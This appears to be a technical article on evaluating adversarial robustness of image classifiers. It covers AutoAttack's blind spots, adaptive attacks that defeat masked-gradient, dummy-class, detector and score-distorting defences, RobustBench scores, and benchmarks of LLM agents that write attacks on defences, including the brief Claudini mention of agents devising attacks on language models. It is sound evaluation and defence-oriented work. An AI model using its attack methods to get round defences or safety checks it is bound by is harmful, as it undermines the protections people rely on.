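Chen and Gu also keep a leaderboard that ranks models by average decision boundary distance, which is RayS's estimate of how much a picture must change before the model labels it differently. The three exposed defences are the bottom three of the 16 models, with average distances between 0.0288 and 0.0305. TRADES averages 0.0403, and the top model averages 0.0480.

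The leaderboard also gives each model's accuracy under RayS, which shows how much weaker RayS is than AutoAttack on better models. The AutoAttack figure for MART comes from RobustBench and the others from Croce and Hein:

| Model | Published | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 64.6% | 59.53% |
| MART, with extra training data | 65.0% | 62.2% | 56.29% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 56.3% | 62.1% | 56.03% |
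| Rice and colleagues | 58.0% | 58.6% | 53.42% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 50.7% | 44.04% |
| MMA | 47.2% | 47.7% | 41.44% |

RayS leaves accuracy 5 to 7 points higher than AutoAttack does on all six defences, so it can reveal an overstated published figure only when the error is larger than this gap. MART's published figure was nearly nine points too high, and RayS lowered it by about three. The figures for MMA and for Rice and colleagues' network were about five points too high, but RayS measured accuracy slightly above both figures and so didn't reveal the errors.

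Because the shortfall varies so little, RayS is better at ranking these models than at measuring their robustness. It ranks all six in the same order as AutoAttack does. By the published figures, MART comes first and the network by Uesato and colleagues fourth, but under AutoAttack the two are almost equally robust.

Chen and Gu say they used all 10,000 test images for the leaderboard, but its figures for TRADES, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation match those from the earlier 1,000-image test to the last decimal, so Chen and Gu may have copied them over. The figure for sensible adversarial training differs, at 43.9% on the leaderboard and 42.5% in the paper.

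Chen and Gu note that RayS can leave truly robust models with higher accuracy than white-box attacks do, and they refer readers to AutoAttack for the best estimate. RayS also uses 40,000 queries per picture, about four times as many as AutoAttack needs when it can't fool the classifier, though the results in Chen and Gu's test barely changed after about 10,000 iterations.

RayS is most useful where parts of AutoAttack can't run. It needs neither gradients nor class scores, so it works on a model that returns only a label. It also works on a classifier with two classes, for which AutoAttack's DLR loss isn't defined.

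## When does AutoAttack overestimate robustness?

AutoAttack overestimates robustness whenever an adversarial example exists but none of its four attacks finds it. Researchers usually discover this with an adaptive attack, which they design for a particular defence after studying how it works. Some known failures involve models that defeat gradient attacks, and others involve defences that change what counts as a wrong answer.

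### A network whose output jumps

AutoAttack's best-documented failure is on k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer's outputs are 5.1, 5.0 and 2.0, so the next layer receives 5.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output by 0.2, the next layer's input jumps to 0, 5.2 and 0. The gradient describes the network's behaviour only up to the next such jump. Xiao and colleagues designed the network this way to make its gradients useless.

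An adversarially trained version had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then ran Square Attack 30 times per image instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had corrected most of the error, but its figure was at least 11 points too high.

Tramèr and colleagues lowered the network's accuracy further with an adaptive attack. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the inventors' 40. The loss swung up and down, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the network's scores for versions of a test picture changed by no more than 0.1%, the scores stayed roughly constant and then jumped.

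"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that an attack on k-winners-take-all networks needs the average slope of the loss over a wider area. Its attack estimated that slope at each of 100 steps from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture. This cut accuracy from a published 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network, and from 13.1% to 0% on one without adversarial training. The attack needs about two million evaluations per picture, roughly 200 times as many as AutoAttack uses on a picture where it fails. Ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 40% accuracy under strong attacks, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network far less robust.

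### The warning that came out of this case

On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished. This is a common sign of masked gradients, so Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack print a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. When they introduced the warning, k-winners-take-all was the only model on their leaderboard that triggered it.

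Other messages appear if the model seems to be randomised, has zero gradients or runs an optimisation loop before it outputs a prediction. According to the code's documentation, as reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, a set of automatic checks dates from September 2021.

The threshold of 0.2 points is low, since the full ensemble can lower robust accuracy 0.24 points further than targeted APGD alone, even on sound CIFAR-10 models. On MNIST, where Square Attack was the strongest component on every model, the warning would probably appear for many sound networks. A warning is therefore a reason to run more tests but doesn't prove that gradients are masked.

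The lack of a warning is even weaker evidence. The check gives a warning only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, so a defence that stops all four attacks doesn't trigger one.

### Components that block gradients

Smaller errors of this kind have appeared at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a component that can be added to a trained network, replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Within that range the output is constant, so the derivative is zero. For one network with this component, RobustBench lists 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the strongest known attack. That attack used APGD and computed the gradient as if the component returned its input unchanged, the same method Athalye and colleagues used in 2018.

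A defence by Kang and colleagues, the stable neural ODE, passes a network's features through a differential equation that is meant to pull slightly altered inputs back to the same point. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the same network without the equation. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples computed on the network without the equation, so the apparent large gain from the equation was an artefact.

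Both defences have a visible component that a suspicious tester could remove or approximate. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows that masking can be just as severe without one. Boytsov and colleagues put a small convolutional network in front of an existing classifier, with a skip connection that adds the original picture to the small network's output. Every part is differentiable, and a check for numerical problems found none, yet AutoAttack's gradient attacks mostly failed.

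Square Attack partly succeeded against single models of this kind, so they could have triggered the warning. Boytsov and colleagues then combined several into a randomised ensemble, which also resisted Square Attack. This is probably because the attack's random search compares scores between queries, and the ensemble's randomness can change a score more than the attack's patch does. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but about 18% under an adaptive attack.

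AutoAttack detected that the ensemble was randomised, but *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes its warning as easy to miss. Testers who follow the warning's advice switch to the version for randomised models, which runs only the two APGD attacks and so omits the one attack that doesn't need gradients. This version averages gradients over random draws, but that doesn't help much if each gradient is misleading.

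AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced in 2024. Their network takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. They reported high accuracy under AutoAttack, and their attacks produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Their adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

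### Dummy classes: an attack with the wrong goal

AutoAttack can also fail when its gradients are good, because they can lead it to an output that doesn't count as an error. Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed a defence in 2024 that has this effect. Their network has two outputs for each class, one real and one dummy. In training, it learns to label an unaltered image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat". At test time, the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that ends at "dummy cat" doesn't change the final label.

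Suppose a picture of a cat has these scores: cat 4, dummy cat 3, dog 2, dummy dog 1. The CW loss raises the strongest rival of "cat", which is "dummy cat". After some steps the scores might be cat 2, dummy cat 5, dog 2.5 and dummy dog 1. The loss has gone from −1 to 3, which normally means success, but the final label is still "cat". With y for the real class and d for its dummy partner, an attack succeeds only if

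max(z_y, z_d) < largest z_i among all the other classes

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack for this condition. DAWA lowers both scores at once by maximising

w · CE(x, y) + (1 − w) · CE(x, d), with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_d)))

Before computing either cross-entropy, DAWA divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, which avoids the problems with scale described earlier. The weight w directs the attack at whichever of the two scores is higher. With c = 2, close to the value that worked best on one of the networks, "cat" gets 88% of the weight on the original cat picture. Once "dummy cat" leads by 3, it gets more than 99%.

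These are the results for three versions of the defence, each built on a different kind of adversarial training, with ε = 8/255:

| Training method, with dummy classes | No attack | PGD | CW loss | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 88.81% | 62.71% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
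| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 63.80% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training | 70.71% | 29.56% | 48.60% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 34.32% | 29.66% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29% | 30.73% | 49.95% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first network, DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps, although AutoAttack takes thousands. The CW loss did worse than plain PGD on five of the six networks, probably because it pushes towards a single rival class, which is usually the dummy class. A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for the first network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA run, but the gap is about 30 points in both sets of figures.

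Yu and colleagues attribute the error to AutoAttack counting the dummy class as a success, but that can't be the whole explanation, because counting harmless changes as errors would make the accuracy too low. The 58.61% must be calculated from the final labels, after the conversion back to real classes, while the search still targets the dummy class.

They also argue that attacking the merged output isn't enough. But if c equals the factor that DAWA applies to the logits, DAWA's gradient is identical to the gradient of −log(p_y + p_d), the cross-entropy for the two classes' combined probability. AutoAttack might therefore do much better if the model were first changed to add up each pair of probabilities. The attack would then already be adaptive, because someone would have to read the defence closely to make that change.

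### Detectors change the goal too

Some defences reject images that look suspicious, so an attack has to both cause an error and avoid detection. AutoAttack is designed only to cause an error. A detector-based defence by Stutz and colleagues kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 36.9% under their own adaptive attack and 31.6% when that attack was combined with black-box attacks. AutoAttack was therefore much weaker than the published evaluation in this case.

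The detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores change. To evade it, an attack has to produce images whose scores respond to noise as a normal image's would. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that common attacks fail to do this for one of two reasons. Minimum-norm attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise restores the correct label. PGD keeps raising the loss, which makes the classifier far more confident than it is on normal images. FAB also stops near the boundary and APGD also keeps raising the loss, so the detector could probably recognize AutoAttack's images by the same signs.

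They picked an ordinary picture of another class, such as a truck, and altered the cat picture until its logits matched the truck's. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures in one configuration and 10% in another. When they averaged the matching over random noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. They had also tested an attack that averages over noise, but it was still designed to produce a confident error, as attacks usually are.

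### Distorted scores

Another group of defences leaves the labels alone and falsifies the scores. These defences target attackers who can query a model but can't see inside it. The best known is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes the margin, the lead of the highest-scoring class over the next, before anyone sees it. In the simplest version,

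shown margin = 2τ · ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

where m is the true margin, τ is a fixed interval length and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With τ = 4, a true margin of 5 appears as 7 and a true margin of 4.5 appears as 7.5. Square Attack keeps a patch only if the margin shrinks, so it rejects a patch that has actually brought the picture closer to an error.

An attacker who knows this can keep the patches that seem to hurt the attack. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither this rule nor its opposite works everywhere. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated it with an attack that alternates between lowering the shown margin and raising it, switching whenever it makes no progress for a while. Under this attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

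They then proposed a replacement that breaks up the curve. With their example settings, true margins of 4.4, 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 appear as about 5.5, 1.3, 4.4 and 1.8. An attacker who reaches 3.6 sees 1.3, and so rejects the next two images because their margins appear higher, although their true margins are lower. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy stays high even under adaptive attacks, but they designed those attacks themselves, and many inventors of defences have wrongly concluded that their own defence withstands adaptive attacks.

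Label-only attacks such as RayS avoid the problem. The module never changes the predicted label, so the decision boundary stays where it was, and RayS measures the same distances with or without the module. Fu and colleagues say their module neither helps nor hinders such attacks. An attacker with the model's weights isn't affected either, since they can remove the module and attack the network behind it. AutoAttack overestimates robustness here only if the tester attacks the system with the module in place. RayS is a useful check in that case, though its own robustness estimates tend to be several points too high.

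### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined in 2020. Nearly all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

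AutoAttack appeared at about the same time and seemed to contradict this. One reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper mentioned AutoAttack and asked why black-box attacks wouldn't evade all of the defences (NeurIPS, 2020). After the reply, the reviewer found the comparison much clearer. Results on the k-winners-take-all defence answer the question well, since AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy on one version and the adaptive attack left 0.16% on another.

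The two sides disagree less than it seems, because neither claims that a fixed set of attacks is enough. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test that every new defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack. Croce and colleagues also ask other researchers to submit adaptive attacks for the models on their leaderboard.

The disagreement is about whether a program could adapt attacks to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues themselves give a reason to think it could. They needed no new techniques to attack the thirteen defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. If the techniques already exist and the difficulty is choosing among them, a computer can try many combinations.

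### Searching through combinations

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that automatically searches for attacks adapted to a given defense. The tool chooses among eight attacks with adjustable settings and several loss functions. It can also change the network before attacking, by removing a layer or replacing a layer's gradient with an approximation. It always checks the resulting images on the original network.

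The tool first tries every possible change to the network with a standard APGD run and keeps the best. It then tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images, and the best four of those on 400, and adds the winner to the final sequence. It repeats the search on the images where the winner failed, until the sequence has three attacks.

On 10 of 24 models, the tool found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the pictures compared with AutoAttack. These are some of the accuracies, with ε at or near 8/255 unless the table gives another limit:

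| Defence | AutoAttack | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Same, with eight attacks in sequence | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, ε = 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| Same, with up to 30 seconds per picture and attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues, ε = 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Adversarial training plus random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
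| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Feature scattering | 36.74% | 37.11% |

The largest gains depended on extra computation. On the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, the tool improved on AutoAttack by only 1.35 points within the standard time limit. The 47-point gain needed attacks that ran for 38 hours, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack. Without that run, nine models would show a large gain.

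The tool's results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points on the five adversarially trained models that Yao and colleagues took from RobustBench. That supports AutoAttack's figures for such models, though not strongly, because the tool chose variations of APGD for all of them. The attacks it found often ran faster than AutoAttack, but for Carmon and colleagues' network, the search and the final attack together took about 14 hours, compared with under 11 for AutoAttack.

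Changing the network made the most difference for a defense that combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the output scores. Yao and colleagues added both to a network that has 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on its own. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 15.27%, so the additions appeared to triple the network's robustness. Yao and colleagues' tool removed the distorting layer before computing gradients and reduced accuracy to 5.24%.

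The tool did better than human experts on one defence and slightly worse on two others. Its sequence of eight attacks left the detector by Stutz and colleagues with 26.87% accuracy, compared with 31.6% under the best combination Stutz and colleagues had found. On a detector by Hu and colleagues, AutoAttack left 6.25% accuracy, the tool 3.07% and Tramèr and colleagues 0%. The tool used a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked because it didn't make the network suspiciously confident. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%. The tool reduced it to 2.31%, even though Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed the type of attack that worked best.

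Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can only combine the components it is given, and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. Against a defense that uses dummy classes, for example, a search that scores attacks by the final label would give its candidates low scores, but it couldn't produce DAWA's loss unless a person had supplied something like it.

### AI agents that write attacks

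A language model that reads a defence's code and writes its own attack doesn't have that limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such agents do. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on it, had written in 2020 that writing such attacks couldn't be automated.

AutoAdvExBench narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrote published ideas as short, clean exercises. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if its attack cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack.

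The agent has to complete four stages: run the defence on an image, make the whole computation differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that to a full iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. It failed on more defences at the first stage than at any other, because it struggled to run old and messy code. None of the models could attack any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

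In one of the later failures, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable component and wrote a gradient for it that just returned the sum of the pixels. This gradient is nonzero, as required, but gives the attack no useful direction. When an attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never correctly identified the remedy, although Athalye and colleagues had published remedies seven years earlier.

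Results improved quickly. In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. The July conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The ensemble also broke 87% of the exercises. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, since a defence that works should keep more than half of its accuracy under attack. These figures come from models well over a year old, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

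More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attack algorithms without human help, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Although the setting differs, this is the same kind of trial and error that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

Their 2020 claim still holds for any fixed list of attacks, but no longer for adaptive attacks in general, because agents have studied unfamiliar defences and broken some of them. A tester can now add an agent's attempt to an AutoAttack run at little cost, since attempts in the March 2025 tests cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence. If the agent breaks the defence, anyone can check the altered images. If it fails, the tester should first find out whether it got the code running.

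## What does an AutoAttack leaderboard score tell you?

An AutoAttack score gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy at one ε, and the bound is usually close for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Most people see these scores on RobustBench, the leaderboard that made AutoAttack the standard test. Croce and colleagues started the leaderboard because thousands of papers had been written on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied on outside researchers to attack the listed defences, but too few did. With AutoAttack, the RobustBench team could test every model themselves without tuning an attack for each one.

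### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the picture are generally not zero. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, and Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks weaker.
2. It has no random component. Averaging gradients over random draws isn't always enough to attack a randomised model. Such a model may also label the same picture differently on each run, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy.
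3. It doesn't run an optimisation loop when it makes a prediction. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very slow, so these defences usually need a custom attack.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they considered reliable scores more important than including every defence. A defence is therefore not necessarily weak because it is missing from the leaderboard. For example, the conditions exclude many purification defences, which try to remove an attacker's changes by repeatedly denoising the picture before classifying it.

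### The AutoAttack score and the best known score

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any attack reported to the site. In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 table for l∞ attacks, the two figures are identical for 82 of the 98 defended models. For another 11, they differ by at most 0.13 percentage points, because their developers had also run the MultiTargeted attack.

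The other five differ by 0.4 to 11.1 points, and all have an unusual component. They are k-winners-take-all, the stable neural ODE, two networks with MeanSparse, and MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench flags the AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable for only the first two.

The choice of column can reverse a conclusion, as the two networks with MeanSparse show:

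| Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Same, with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| Same, with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse seems to make both networks more robust under AutoAttack, but less robust by the best known figures. RobustBench ranks models by the best known figure, so the first network is at the top. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks by the AutoAttack column instead and calls the MeanSparse version the most robust model.

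Identical figures in the two columns may mean that other attacks failed to improve on AutoAttack, or only that nobody tried any.

### The top of the CIFAR-10 table

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the leading network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it adversarially on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. It scores 73.71%, about 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, which scores 44.04%.

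The table is no longer a reliable guide to the newest results. Bunzel's July 2026 paper also counts 98 models, none of them from after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for a large vision transformer. That model would rank first, but the April copy of the table doesn't include it.

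Wu and colleagues report only AutoAttack results for their final models. They also trained with strong label smoothing, which can mask gradients, but smoothing probably doesn't explain much of the score, because a smaller transformer had 70.52% accuracy without it and 70.98% with it.

Small differences between scores mean little. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 74%, chance can shift a score by about 0.9 points either way, although comparing two models on the same images is more precise. Scores also depend on the testing procedure. The shortened AutoAttack in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* gives scores about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, which is more than the gap between fourth and fifth place.

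Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The leading model mislabels 6.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model.

### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

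In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack's changes at ε = 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can catch them. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse detail there is, either in the picture or, in another version, in the network's internal features. It passes these measurements to a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote.

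They count an attack as successful only if it fools the network and escapes the detector:

success under detection = share of pictures fooled × share of altered pictures that the detector misses

These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Fools the network | Also escapes the picture detector | Also escapes the feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
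| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Original CW, l2 | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

The detector caught nearly all of the images AutoAttack produced, but did little better than guessing on those from DeepFool and CW. DeepFool and CW search for small changes, while PGD and AutoAttack can make changes up to the allowed limit, ε. PGD was just as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the objection applies to all fixed-ε attacks.

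The main weakness of this argument is that none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. AutoAttack does not optimise for a normal-looking Fourier pattern, but an attacker who knew about the detector would have reason to. Pintor and colleagues showed how much a detector's apparent success can depend on the attack by retesting two defences that reject suspicious inputs, each on 100 pictures. One had 77% robust accuracy in a repeat of its original evaluation, but 1% after they increased the attack's number of steps and normalised its gradients. The other fell from 75% to 3% when the attack also avoided the output for rejected pictures.

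If the test set contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the scores that Lorenz and colleagues report imply that the picture detector also wrongly rejected about 8% of the unaltered ones. Their measure of success doesn't count these false alarms.

They also attacked a network with ordinary training, whereas most RobustBench models are adversarially trained. Changes that fool a robust network may look quite different from those that fool an ordinary one, so the detection rates might not apply to RobustBench models.

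Their second objection is that results on small pictures don't reliably predict results on larger ones. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's changes escaped the picture detector, compared with 4.3% at 64 × 64. The changes were easier to detect in the larger pictures, but this doesn't show whether a defence that works on small pictures also works on large ones.

Wu and colleagues note that transformers lead RobustBench's ImageNet table while WideResNets dominate its CIFAR-10 table, which is another reason to doubt that CIFAR-10 rankings carry over to ImageNet. A tester who cares about large photographs should therefore use the ImageNet results, though RobustBench uses a smaller perturbation limit there, ε = 4/255.

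### What a single ε hides

Bartoldson and colleagues provide better evidence that 8/255 can be too large. In a small study, they showed people AutoAttack pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would classify only about 90% of AutoAttack's pictures correctly, because some changes make the original label wrong. For example, a picture of a horse may no longer look like a horse after the attack.

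If that estimate is right, the leading model is about 16 points below human performance, and a score of 100% would be meaningless. Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that scores would level off near 90% as models and datasets grow. Reaching human performance with current methods would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs.

A single limit also hides how a model behaves at other limits. Suppose half of model A's test pictures have their nearest adversarial example at 7/255 and half at 9/255. For model B, the distances are 2/255 and 20/255. Their robust accuracies are:

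| Limit ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 50% |

At 8/255 the models look equally robust, but A is much safer against small changes. B would score higher on an average distance, such as the ADBD that RayS estimates, with 11/255 against A's 8/255. The most informative result is the whole curve of accuracy against ε, which a tester can draw from the distances that FAB or RayS finds for each picture. A tester learns little, though, from distances so large that the altered picture no longer matches its label.

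Repeating a fixed-ε attack at several limits gives a rougher version of the curve. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses five l∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.3, as well as several l2 and l1 limits.

### How defence papers use AutoAttack in 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, higher than any model on RobustBench. Its method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), adds a pretraining stage to AKOrN, an existing network of simulated oscillators that influence their neighbours. In this stage, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. OPL needs no adversarial training and used about 1/358 as much training computation as RobustBench's leading model.

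The oscillators start in random states, so RobustBench's rules exclude the model. Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's randomised version, and they point out that the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. They also ran PGD, Square Attack and a transfer attack, which used adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50:

| Attack | AKOrN | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
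| AutoAttack, randomised version | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | not given | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | not given | 81.81% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

Square Attack lowered accuracy less than AutoAttack did, which Habibi and colleagues take as a sign that the gradients are informative. But the transfer attack, which doesn't use OPL's gradients, lowered OPL's accuracy six points further than AutoAttack did. On AKOrN alone, AutoAttack was stronger than the transfer attack, as expected. Pretraining therefore improved accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack, so much of the gain may come from gradient masking.

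Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further, but they didn't design one for OPL. They also trained a version with fixed starting states, which scored 76.81% under their usual protocol. Running the full AutoAttack on that version would be a good next test. The training may also be unstable, since their table lists two runs with identical settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13%.

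*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes more careful claims about SAFER, its defence for models that keep adjusting to new data while in use. The main tests used PGD examples computed on another network, and a further test used AutoAttack examples from that network to check that the gains weren't specific to PGD. A separate test attacked the complete defence. The paper concludes that SAFER's robustness applies only to attacks crafted on another model, and that defending against a fully adaptive attacker remains an open problem.

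Other papers add only familiar attacks to AutoAttack, or none. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step CW attack and AutoAttack. The extra attacks are mostly simpler relatives of APGD and would probably miss the same weaknesses. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, use only AutoAttack to compare adversarially trained networks with different activation functions. Using AutoAttack alone is more reasonable for a study of ordinary adversarial training than for a new kind of defence. But they trained each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the small differences.

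### How to test a new defence

The first step is to check that a gradient attack works at all, because a broken attack and a robust model can give the same score. Pintor and colleagues first look for zero gradients on ten pictures. They also measure the loss at 100 random points very close to each picture, and treat an average change of 10% or more as a sign that the gradients are unreliable. These checks take little compute, and if one fails, there is no point in attacking the whole test set before fixing the problem.

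After the attack, they check whether it had converged. They take the best loss so far at each step and calculate

recent progress = change over the last 10 steps / change over the whole run

If the loss rises from 1 to 5 and the last ten steps account for the rise from 4.8 to 5, recent progress is 0.2/4, or 5%. Their threshold is 1%, so this test ended too early, and the attack needs more steps or a different step size. A flat loss wouldn't prove that the attack had succeeded, since the attack may be stuck.

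Evaluators should run the standard AutoAttack on the full test set, at the ε that comparable papers use. Its fixed settings prevent the defence's inventor from accidentally weakening the test, and they make the score comparable with others. For a randomised defence, evaluators should use the randomised version and, if possible, also run the standard version on a copy with the randomness fixed. They should always test the images the attack produces on the complete defence, including any detector or filter.

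The next step is to run RayS on a few hundred of the pictures where AutoAttack failed to fool the classifier, since RayS may succeed where masked gradients or distorted scores stopped AutoAttack. Comparing only the two overall accuracies could miss this, because RayS usually leaves accuracy several points higher on sound models. If RayS fools the classifier on even one of these pictures within ε, AutoAttack's score is too high. A transfer attack from an undefended network is also worth adding, since it takes little compute and revealed the problem with OPL.

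You have enough results only after that to check for warning signs, such as a weaker attack that beats a stronger one, accuracy that hardly falls as ε grows, or an unusually large gap between similar attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD with the CW loss usually give an accuracy only about one point above AutoAttack's, so a much larger gap on a similar network needs an explanation. Automatic thresholds can be too lenient. *Auto-ART* sets its threshold for the difference between white-box and black-box results at 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, OPL's six-point gap would pass.

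The tester can also use the warning signs to design the last test, an adaptive attack. If gradients are zero, the tester can replace the component responsible with a smooth approximation. If they are unstable, the tester can average them over random draws or nearby points. If the attack fools the classifier but not the complete defence, it needs a new loss that includes the detector or whatever else stopped it.

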